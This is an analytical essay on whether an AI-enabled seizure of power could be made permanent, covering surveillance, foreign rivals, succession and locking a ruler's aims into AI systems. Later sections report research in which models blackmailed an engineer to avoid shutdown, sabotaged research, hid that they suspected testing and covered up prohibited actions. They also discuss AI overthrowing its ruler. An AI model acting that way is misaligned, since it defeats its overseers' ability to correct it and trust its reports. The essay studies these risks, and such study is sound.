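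The ruler might also mislead himself. Popplewell argues that the Stasi gave the party leadership a distorted picture of society because it shared the party's ideological assumptions and treated popular discontent as a problem that more energetic propaganda could solve. A former analyst recalled that each level of the organisation condensed the reports from below, so that the original information no longer reached headquarters. AI could avoid this loss by letting a ruler search the raw reports himself, but it would not help if he had trained it to avoid unwelcome subjects. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) traces how authoritarian control of information reappears in the topics that language models refuse to discuss. A ruler could keep an uncensored model for his own use, provided he wanted to hear its answers and the people who maintained it dared to leave them uncensored.

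End-to-end encryption is a more direct obstacle. On services such as WhatsApp and Signal, it lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message, so a government could not simply collect the 10,000 tokens a day in the cost estimate. It could get round this without breaking the encryption, by requiring phones to scan messages before encrypting them or by studying who contacts whom. Automated accounts that passed as sympathisers could also do some of the work of the Stasi's 189,000 informers. A few friends who meet in person would still be hard to detect, but a movement large enough to overthrow a government has to recruit strangers, any of whom might be an informer or an automated account.

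### How much surveillance finality requires

The BStU, the German agency that managed the Stasi's files, says that the Stasi's staff and informers kept all of East German society under "total surveillance", but the regime still fell. A system that stopped all organised resistance would have to capture private conversations as well as messages, recognise plans that people had disguised or only just made, and act correctly every time. No existing system comes close, and better AI would not by itself put microphones in people's homes.

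A ruler can stay in power without stopping all organised resistance. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published a study of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services. They found that censors left much harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets, including posts that supported the government. Millions of people can despise a ruler without endangering him if none of them knows when the others will act. Forethought suggests that even an institution that already dominated the world might only need to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or settling space beyond its control. The ruler of a single country would have more to worry about, including strikes at power stations and crowds too large for his forces, but he could still ignore most of what his subjects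 did.

Crude attempts to disrupt coordination can backfire. On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms. Four days later young people protested in Kathmandu, partly in anger at the ban, and police killed nineteen people. The prime minister resigned the next day. AI would allow a government to be more selective. It could delay one message, hide one video or separate two groups that were about to unite, while everyone else's phone worked normally. This interference would not provoke protests if people never learned of it.

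Surveillance of this kind could plausibly prevent a mass uprising for years, perhaps decades, in a country where the government controlled the networks. It would be less reliable over centuries, because even a rare failure becomes likely given enough opportunities. If an uprising evaded surveillance and succeeded once every hundred years on average, a regime would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one for a century.

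The people who run the surveillance system would also remain a danger to the ruler. Erich Mielke had headed the Stasi since 1957 and knew more about East Germany's leaders than anyone else. When the Politburo met on 17 October 1989 to remove Erich Honecker as leader, Mielke turned against him with the rest. Software could do the work of Mielke's 91,000 employees, but whoever controlled its reports to the ruler could still hide a plot from him.

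## Could foreign states or rival holders of advanced AI undo the seizure?

East Germany's leaders relied on the Soviet army as well as the Stasi. Soviet tanks crushed an uprising against them in 1953. In 1989 the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 soldiers in the country, but Mikhail Gorbachev left them in their barracks and the regime fell. Even a ruler with tight control of his own country doesn't control what other governments decide, and some of them have large armies, nuclear weapons and advanced AI.

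The strongest versions of the irreversibility claim must therefore also assume something about the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours argues that a regime hoping to last for millennia would first have to dominate a large part of the world, which no totalitarian state has come close to doing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill allows that one country could use AI to entrench its constitution, and thinks this could last indefinitely if the country later dominated the world or kept its share of global power. So the regime would need either a lead so large that nobody could resist it, or a defence so strong that nobody would think it worth attacking. A regime that only has to outlast its founder needs much less, since other countries might leave it alone.

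### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could gain such a lead by conquest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025) examines an alternative, in which the leading country in AI grows its economy until all the others are insignificant by comparison.

Take a country with a quarter of world output, roughly the share of the United States. Suppose AI lets it grow by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. Its output starts at one third of everyone else's combined. To produce 90 per cent of the total, it needs nine times everyone else's output, so the ratio has to rise 27-fold. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.262, each year, so the time required is

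ln 27 / ln 1.262 ≈ 14 years.

The country would pass half of world output after a little under five years.

| Leader's annual growth | Annual growth elsewhere | Years to 90% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 5 |
| 30% | 3% | 14 |
| 30% | 10% | 20 |
| 30% | 20% | 41 |
| 30% | 30% | Never |

No large economy has sustained annual growth near 30 per cent. China averaged about 10 per cent for three decades after 1978, and Forethought concedes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth greatly. Its argument rests on a feedback loop. If machines can do all the work, a country can spend its output on building more machines, which produce more output. In the simplest version, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so the leader keeps pulling away. Forethought thinks output might eventually double within weeks, which would make fourteen years a large overestimate.

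Trade and copying would lengthen the period. Countries that trade freely grow together, so the other three quarters of the world economy could form a bloc and outgrow the leader. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world on its own. If the others learned to match the leader's growth after five years, its share would stop rising at about 52 per cent.

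### What rivals could do meanwhile

Other countries would have the advantage in the early years, when they still produced most of the world's goods. They could refuse to sell the regime what its machines need. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and the machines that print them come from a single Dutch company, ASML. A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would depend less on his own citizens but more on these suppliers. But an embargo would work slowly, because the chips he already owned would run for years, and it would also hurt the countries that imposed it. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level.

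Rivals could also copy the leader's technology. Forethought notes that OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Foreign developers can train their models on the answers of any system they can pay to use, and engineers can take apart any robot they can buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories build better machines. If they helped factories in Germany, for example, the new machines would be in Germany.

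This is the best reason to doubt that one country would outgrow the rest, but it is weaker after a coup. In a democracy, companies would press the government to let them sell abroad. Forethought notes that a small group with obedient AI throughout the government and the economy could block those sales and accept the lost income. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter adds that leaks and spying would decline once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets. He thinks that even a small country could then outgrow the world, given a long enough head start, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. A frightened rival would consider both an attack and an embargo.

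Rivals would have to act early. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) ran 4,000 simulations of two economies competing over twenty years. The leader had an initial advantage lasting between three months and two years. In about a fifth of the runs the follower was on course to catch up. In about half, the leader ended up with at least a hundred times the follower's income, and nearly all of these runs included AI progress that reinforced itself.

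These shares are not forecasts, because the high share of runaway leads largely reflects the range from which Sytsma randomly drew the strength of the feedback. More than 60 per cent of the values in that range make a technological lead grow by itself. His findings about timing are more useful. When the follower responded only after the leader had become five times richer, the strongest response was to restrict the leader's technology, hardware and investment together. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12 per cent of runs with it. Acting sooner raised the second figure to about 25 per cent.

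Sytsma stresses that such an economic advantage is not permanent and is not the same as the power to coerce others. Russia produces only about 2 per cent of world output, but its nuclear weapons have kept NATO from fighting it directly over Ukraine. A regime with 90 per cent of world output would still have to overcome such weapons before it could dictate to everyone.

### How far apart AI developers are

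At the end of 2026, no country or company is so far ahead that others could not resist it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. The leading American companies are also close together. On the same index, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each moved ahead of the trend at times in 2024 and at other times fell six or seven months behind it.

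Other measures of the gap between the United States and China vary. *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the two countries' best models at just 2.7 per cent. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, especially on tests where all the best models do well. The gap may also be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it could reach nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

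Some of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire writes that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model at the time.

| Comparison with the best closed models | How far open-weight models trail |
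|---|---|
| General index, early 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, British government, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Private tests | 8–10 months |

The general figure comes from Epoch AI, and the October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the British estimate. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on 17 tests. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide, and the gap may be closer to nine months than to four.

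These figures mean that a usurper in most countries would face foreigners with better AI than his. Only someone who seized power in the United States, or perhaps in China, could expect to start at the frontier. But the figures cover only publicly available models. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, and a plotter inside one of those companies might have access to them. Governments with equally good models could also differ in power, because one with a hundred times as many chips could run a hundred times as many copies.

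The importance of a seven-month lead depends on the speed of change. If two otherwise equal countries each grew by 30 per cent a year and one was seven months ahead, the leader would be about 17 per cent richer. If their output doubled every month, the leader would be 128 times as rich.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The independent evaluator METR found evidence that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises these findings from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks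 examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

If a follower seven months behind kept to the old pace while the leader doubled it, the gap after a year would be nineteen months of progress at the old pace. If the leader moved at 1.1 times the old pace, the gap would be about eight months, and at 2.9 times it would be about thirty. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the acceleration could also compound. She estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive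 to double the overall pace, because computing power also limits progress. She adds that each further improvement takes more work to find, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

But followers will probably speed up too. Within months they will have models about as good as those that sped up Anthropic's research, and they can use them in the same way if they have enough chips. So although the finding doesn't show that a runaway lead has begun, it makes one more plausible within a few years, particularly for a country that can deny chips to its rivals.

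### Deterrence

A regime can also keep foreign armies out without being a leading power. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, though the country has a tiny economy and gets most of its imports from China. Even before its first nuclear test in 2006, artillery within range of Seoul made attacking North Korea very dangerous, and it now has perhaps fifty nuclear warheads. Muammar Qaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

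The United States and China, the two countries where an AI-enabled seizure of power would matter most to the rest of the world, already have arsenals large enough to deter invasion. If someone seized power in either country, with or without AI, no foreign army would invade to restore the old constitution.

But deterrence protects a regime only against attack from outside. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 despite having tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Deterrence would also protect the regime's rivals, because a usurper in Washington could not conquer China or Russia while they could still retaliate. To conquer them, he would need a nearly perfect missile defence. If a rival launched 300 warheads and he intercepted 99 per cent of them, three would still get through. His rivals would notice him building the defence and could respond by adding missiles or hiding them better.

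A regime that relied on deterrence would have to keep its weapons effective against every new invention over centuries. MacAskill observes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. He thinks advanced technology might one day give defenders a permanent advantage, particularly if people settle distant star systems. On Earth, a dictatorship that fell behind its rivals in AI research could lose its deterrent within a few years.

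### Removing a ruler from outside

Foreign intervention has removed few dictators, and a regime can survive its ruler's removal. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with the support of the army and the supreme court, and the Trump administration chose to work with her. Edmundo González, who had won the 2024 election, did not take office. Because Rodríguez came from the same ruling group as Maduro, the regime survived by Geddes and colleagues' definition.

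The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Within two weeks, a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba to replace him. The attack ended Ali Khamenei's rule of more than 36 years, but the institutions that selected his successor kept working during the war.

Intervention worked much better in the Gambia. Yahya Jammeh lost the presidential election in December 2016 after 22 years in power and refused to leave. West African governments sent in troops the following month, and the Gambian army chief said his men would not fight. Jammeh went into exile within days, and the election's winner, Adama Barrow, became president. The neighbouring governments had an elected successor they were willing to install and faced a small army that would not defend the ruler. An automated army might have fought, and foreign governments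 might have been less willing to risk their own soldiers against it.

Foreign governments may also help the usurper. Russia supported Alexander Lukashenko against his own people, and a powerful state might prefer a usurper who sells it oil over an elected government that won't. Even a well-meaning foreign army that captured an AI-enabled ruler would have to keep his AI systems out of his deputy's hands.

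### Rivals inside the country

Domestic rivals could act sooner than foreign ones. Forethought considers a coup significantly more likely if only one project is developing frontier AI. Suppose one company supplies all the prime minister's security systems, while parliament and the largest regional government use a competitor's. The competitor's AI could help them check the state's software for secret loyalties before a crisis. If the prime minister tried to cut off their salaries and communications during a crisis, it could help them keep both going.

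The ruler could also send police to occupy these rivals' data centres or take command of a region's forces. In June 2025 President Trump took control of California's National Guard over the governor's objections. Companies and regional governments are therefore most useful before and during an attempted seizure. If it succeeds, the ruler can disarm them one at a time, which isn't possible with a foreign state that has nuclear weapons. A company might also want power for itself. Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds the idea "strikingly plausible".

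Giving more people access to advanced AI would also give more of them the means to attempt a seizure. Suppose one person controls the best AI, has a 10 per cent chance of trying to seize power, and would succeed nine times out of ten because nobody could resist. The risk of a successful seizure is 9 per cent. If ten people had equally good AI and each was just as likely to try, the chance of at least one attempt would rise to 65 per cent. The risk of a successful seizure would still fall if each attempt had less than about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding against the other nine people.

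Wide access to advanced AI could plausibly make coups less likely to succeed, since they usually succeed only when other armed forces don't intervene. It would help much less against a sudden cyberattack or an engineered disease, which can do its damage before anyone responds. This is a reason to treat giving courts, parliaments and competing suppliers access to a model differently from letting anyone download it, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. But even if wider access led to more attempts to seize power, each success would be easier to reverse. If one of ten roughly equal rivals seized power, the other nine would still have AI as good as his and could try to remove him until he disarmed them.

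## Would the regime survive its founder, and would its AI stay loyal?

A ruler who has disarmed every rival will still grow old. Since 1950 the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup. Better medicine and better methods of holding on to power may each explain part of the rise.

A dictator's death rarely brings down his regime. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of these cases, compared with 43 per cent after dictators left office in other ways. Their article, *When Dictators Die* (2016), concludes that today's ageing autocrats will probably leave their systems intact.

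This seems to conflict with the record of personalist regimes, which usually fell with their ruler. But most of those rulers lost power by force, and a coup or uprising that removes one man often removes his circle too. A dictator who dies in office was never overthrown, so his regime was probably stronger than most. A regime that lasts a year after his death may also still fall later.

When a founder dies, policy is more likely to change than the regime. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes three years after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping began opening China's economy two years after Mao Zedong died. According to Forethought, Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. Caplan writes in *What the Future Holds* that "succession is the key to longevity" for totalitarian states, and that the great technological danger is anything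 that helps them manage succession. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he calls China "amazingly lucky" to have got Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic. But the Soviet Communist Party ruled for 38 years after Stalin's death, and China's still rules fifty years after Mao's. Their deaths made life much less terrible for their subjects but did not bring free elections.

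### A dictator who never aged

If succession softens such regimes, an ageless ruler could be very dangerous. In *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) report that Caplan gave an 80 per cent chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Their guest, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, disagreed. He used data on political leaders to estimate how age changes a ruler's risk of losing power, then calculated how long rulers would stay in power if they didn't age. Authoritarian leaders held power for about 12 years on average, and would have held it for only four more without ageing. Sandberg said few dictators last long enough for old age to matter, because the people around them usually get rid of them first.

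Sandberg gave this estimate in conversation and said it came from "a little statistical model". Five years later Forethought still listed the results as forthcoming, and he does not appear to have published them since, so other researchers can't check how he chose the leaders or separated age from time in office.

The estimate also depends on the other dangers a dictator faces. Suppose a ruler has a constant annual risk *r* of losing power for reasons unrelated to age, and that old age will kill him *L* years after he takes over. His expected time in power is

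(1 − e^(−*rL*)) / *r*

years, or 1/*r* if he never ages. If *r* is 6.25 per cent and *L* is 22 years, he can expect 12 years with ageing and 16 without, which matches Sandberg's figures. If AI cut the other risks to 1 per cent a year, he could expect 20 years with ageing and 100 without. Ending ageing would add eighty years to his rule instead of four.

Caplan's figure for Stalin implies an annual risk of about a third of 1 per cent over the 65 years from Stalin's death to the interview. At 6.25 per cent a year, an ageless Stalin would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting that long. His risk was probably well below 6.25 per cent by 1953, when he was much safer than the average dictator, but Caplan has to assume that it would have stayed extremely low for two more generations. Sandberg's estimate is thus a good reason not to worry much about ordinary ageless dictators, but it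 is little reassurance about a ruler whose AI has replaced the insiders who would otherwise remove him.

No treatment yet stops human ageing. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Against immortality* expects research to add a year of life every now and then, which would give societies time to adjust. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that advanced AI could speed up medicine dramatically. But a ruler might not need to live longer if his AI kept serving his aims after he died.

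### Who inherits the machines

Armed men settled the succession after both Stalin and Mao. In June 1953 army officers arrested Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, at a meeting of the party leadership. In October 1976 the leadership's guards arrested Mao's widow and her allies. The historian Joseph Torigian discusses these struggles in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023). In his book *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, he argues that personal standing and control of the armed forces and secret police mattered more than policy in these struggles.

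If machines did the work of those officers and guards, the succession would depend on whom the machines obeyed next. A ruler could name an heir, but the heir would have a reason to hasten his death. If he kept the choice secret or put it off, he might die before anyone knew whom to obey. He could have the machines obey a committee, but its members might disagree.

Human heirs also have their own aims. Francisco Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles, and told Spaniards that everything was "tied up, and well tied up". Franco died in November 1975. Juan Carlos appointed a reforming prime minister the following summer, and in June 1977 Spain held its first free election in 41 years. A ruler who distrusted human heirs might prefer to leave power to an AI system whose aims would never change.

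### Storing a ruler's aims

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how such an arrangement might work. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and define it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

The ruler first needs a record of his aims detailed enough to settle questions he never considered. Written instructions do this badly. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology. But an AI system could spend years discussing difficult cases with the ruler and then apply what it had learned to new ones. If scientists learned to reproduce a human brain in software, he could also store a copy of his mind.

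He then has to keep the record intact. Computers store information as separate digits, so a machine can compare several copies and restore any digit that differs from the majority. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given digit, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a trillion. Running each part of a calculation on several machines and using the most common answer protects calculations in the same way. The checking needed per step grows slowly with the length of the calculation, so a trillion steps need only about a third more checking per step than a billion. Keeping copies in many places would protect the record from a fire or an earthquake.

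Preserving the record does not keep the AI's aims fixed, because the AI has to learn about a changing world. Learning can change what a person wants, and it might change an AI's aims too. This gradual change is called value drift, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to limit it.

- **Resets.** The regime could regularly return working systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needed to know.
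- **Comparing copies.** It could give several fresh copies the same facts in different orders. If their answers depended on the order, something other than the stored aims was influencing them. Copies that knew less could also question those that had learned more, and report any conclusion that broke a rule the ruler never wanted broken.
- **Majority votes.** It could have many systems with slightly different experience decide independently, so that random drift in a few of them made no difference.

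MacAskill compares the first method to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. If the copies still disagreed, the regime could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic. It could also keep its systems away from arguments that destabilized them or, in the extreme case, stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

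Majority votes work well against random errors. If each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging wrongly, a vote of three is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time and a vote of five 0.9 per cent. But copies of one model share its training and therefore its flaws. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw affects every copy in the same way, adding more votes cannot bring the risk below 1 per cent. Error correction would preserve such a flaw along with everything else.

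Resets have a different weakness. A copy restarted after forty years knows only what someone tells it about those years, so whoever writes the briefing can influence the decision. Forethought proposes that the copies help decide what other copies should learn, which would make the briefing harder to manipulate. The copies would still depend on sensors, archives and other systems for their facts.

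Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the argument about preserving information solid, as they do their argument that an institution which already dominated the world could fend off disruption. They are somewhat less certain that AI systems could be given the intended aims and kept from drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. As elsewhere in their report, they are judging whether this is feasible, not how likely it is, and they do not claim that such an institution would be possible as soon as AGI arrived.

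### The ruler's dilemma

A ruler who automates his army to escape disloyal generals has to trust the machines more than he trusted the generals. He could play the generals off against one another, and an officer who learned of a plot might warn him. Once he has dismissed most of these people, hardly anyone is left to notice if the machines stop obeying, or to shut them down. If he keeps enough people to switch the machines off, he faces the danger of a coup again.

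The founder could use AI systems to watch one another, as dictators have used rival security services. This would help if different developers had built the systems independently, but he would then depend on several developers, any of which might have given its system a secret loyalty. If he bought every system from one developer, the systems being watched and those watching them might fail together.

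The consequences of disloyalty depend on why the AI disobeys. If developers had trained it to respect the law, it might refuse to fire on a crowd, and the ruler's opponents could win. If it pursued aims of its own, it might overthrow him and keep power itself, leaving his subjects no freer and perhaps in greater danger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if people keep building more capable AI without learning to control its aims, the likely result is a world ruled by such systems rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

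That warning applies to AI able to run a state without people. If a less capable system failed, the ruler would probably lose a working army and his opponents would have a chance to remove him. So unreliable AI makes a lasting human dictatorship less likely, but only some of its failures would let people regain control.

Alignment is the task of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a regime seeking permanence would face a relatively easy version of this task. Its AI would need only human-level ability, and the AI's aims would only have to be close to those of its makers. The regime could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could stop anyone else from using faster AI that was less carefully controlled. But it could do that only if it dominated the world. The ruler of one country would have to keep up with foreign states whose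 developers might take fewer precautions.

### How well trained character holds up

Most current evidence about AI loyalty comes from developers trying to make their models behave well. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that leading models, including the company's own Claude, sometimes did serious harm in fictional tests. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out. It measured how often an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

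| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also reasons about its values | 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right behaviour made little difference until they included good reasons for it. The advice data worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though in all its conversations a person, not the AI, faced the dilemma. The rate rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

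The results differed more outside these tests. In a separate set of automated audits, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can therefore hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

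Lindsey (2026), head of this work's companion effort to study models from the inside, described a similar pattern in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions.

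A ruler could train his machines on thousands of examples of following orders, and they might obey every day for years. But narrow training is least reliable in rare situations that are unlike the routine work, such as a mutiny, a disputed succession or an order to fire on a crowd. These situations decide whether he survives. Machines built from the same model might also all fail at once. If 10,000 copies misread the same order, they could all stop fighting in the same minute, whereas 10,000 soldiers would each make up their own minds.

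Developers are also getting better at training AI to behave as they intend. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and such gains survived further training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical final training could still adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. A ruler's engineers could in principle use the same methods to teach an AI reasons for obeying him.

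Nobody has shown that these methods would work as well for personal obedience. Anthropic was teaching principles that much human writing supports, and its models had already learned from that writing. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from earlier text, including science fiction about AI that turns on people. A dictator's AI army might do the same where its loyalty training has gaps. Their experiments also measured misconduct in staged dilemmas, and none tested loyalty to a person over decades.

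### Looking inside the machine

A ruler could try to check his AI's loyalty by examining its internal workings instead of waiting for a crisis. A disloyal system that recognises a behavioural test can behave well until the real event. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to translate another model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. It also helped automated investigators find what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

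Researchers disagree about how far such methods can go. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards more immediate problems. Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Understanding each neuron would still not mean knowing what the whole system would do when its ruler died.

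Checking may also become harder as models improve. People now learn much about a model from the reasoning it writes down before it answers. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. A ruler would therefore need people or other AI systems who could inspect the model's internal workings, and he would have to trust them too if he couldn't follow their work himself.

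### A change of mind

Even perfectly loyal AI would not stop the ruler from changing his mind. Chiang Ching-kuo had run the secret police for his father, Taiwan's dictator, before he came to power. In 1987, under pressure from the opposition and the United States, he ended 38 years of martial law. The prime minister who postponed her country's election could also let the vote go ahead.

A founder could guard against her own change of mind by having her security systems obey her original aims instead of her current orders. If she later regretted the seizure, a fresh copy of the original system might treat her regret as drift from those aims, or as a sign that someone was threatening her. But she would then be subject to machines she could not overrule. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could not later change.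 Most rulers would probably keep the final say, so persuasion, remorse or the ordinary changes of old age could still alter their regimes.

A small group that shared power would have to settle what the AI should do when its members disagreed. Stalin's heirs first ruled together, but within five years Khrushchev had defeated the others. Forethought suggests that people with different aims could jointly design an AI system to enforce a compromise between them. Such a system could prevent a similar struggle, provided each member could verify that it did not secretly favour another.

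Copies of the ruler might quarrel as well. MacAskill imagines that Stalin uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and argues that such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsiders interfered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more cautious about copied humans, because each copy might pursue its own happiness. Stalin wanted power for himself and trusted almost nobody, so his copies could be a danger to one another. AI designed from scratch to serve one goal would avoid this problem if its designers got the goal right.

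### New technology and competition

Robin Hanson has given two reasons to doubt that any set of aims would last. The first is that minds age. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of brain emulations, he predicts that even minds in software would become less flexible with experience, much as old programs become harder to modify. The regime could restart a younger copy, but that copy would have to learn about everything that had changed, and its aims might drift as it learned.

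His other reason is competition. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson describes colonists spreading through space, where those who spread fastest come to dominate, whatever their original goals. On Earth, new technology has likewise rewarded some ways of living over others. Japan had almost given up firearms, but its government hurried to rearm after American warships arrived in 1853. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that such pressures matter only when rivals are roughly equal. A power that already dominated everyone could ignore these pressures, and could even stop technological progress if it threatened its control.

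The ruler of a single country could not safely freeze his AI army in its most thoroughly tested state, because foreign developers release better models every few months and it would soon be out of date. He would have to keep replacing it and make each new model loyal again. If he replaced his systems once a year, and each replacement had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal failure of loyalty, he would have about a 61 per cent chance of getting through fifty years. If each replacement had a 5 per cent chance of failure, he would have about an 8 per cent chance.

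## How long would a regime last if several of these premises held together?

A ruler whose AI stayed loyal through every replacement could still fall to a mutiny, an uprising or a foreign army, and these dangers add up. A regime's annual risk of collapse is roughly the sum of the risks from each exit route. If insider coups carry a 4 per cent risk each year, mass uprisings 1 per cent and foreign intervention 1 per cent, the total is about 6 per cent. (The exact figure is 5.9 per cent, because a regime can fall only once.)

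If the risks *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on stay the same from year to year, the regime's expected duration in years is

1 / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ).

A regime with a total risk of ending of 6 per cent a year therefore lasts about 17 years on average. Closing off one way a regime can end removes only that risk from the total, so the regime lasts longer on average but does not become permanent.

### Closing the routes one by one

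All the numbers in this example are illustrative. It starts with a regime that is expected to last 15 years, and so has a 6.7 per cent risk of ending each year. Past personalist regimes lasted a median of 8 years, and autocratic regimes in general lasted a median of 14. At constant risk, those medians correspond to averages of about 12 and 20 years, so 15 lies between them.

Suppose insiders account for two thirds of a regime's risk of falling, mass uprisings and public pressure for one fifth, and foreign intervention and assassination for the remaining two fifteenths. These shares are close to Svolik's figures for how dictators lost power, which are only a rough guide to how regimes end.

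If AI closed the insider route completely and changed nothing else, a third of the risk would remain and the expected duration would triple to 45 years. If AI instead cut the insider and mass risks by 95 per cent and the others by half, the annual risk would be

(13/15 × 0.05 + 2/15 × 0.5) / 15 ≈ 0.73 per cent,

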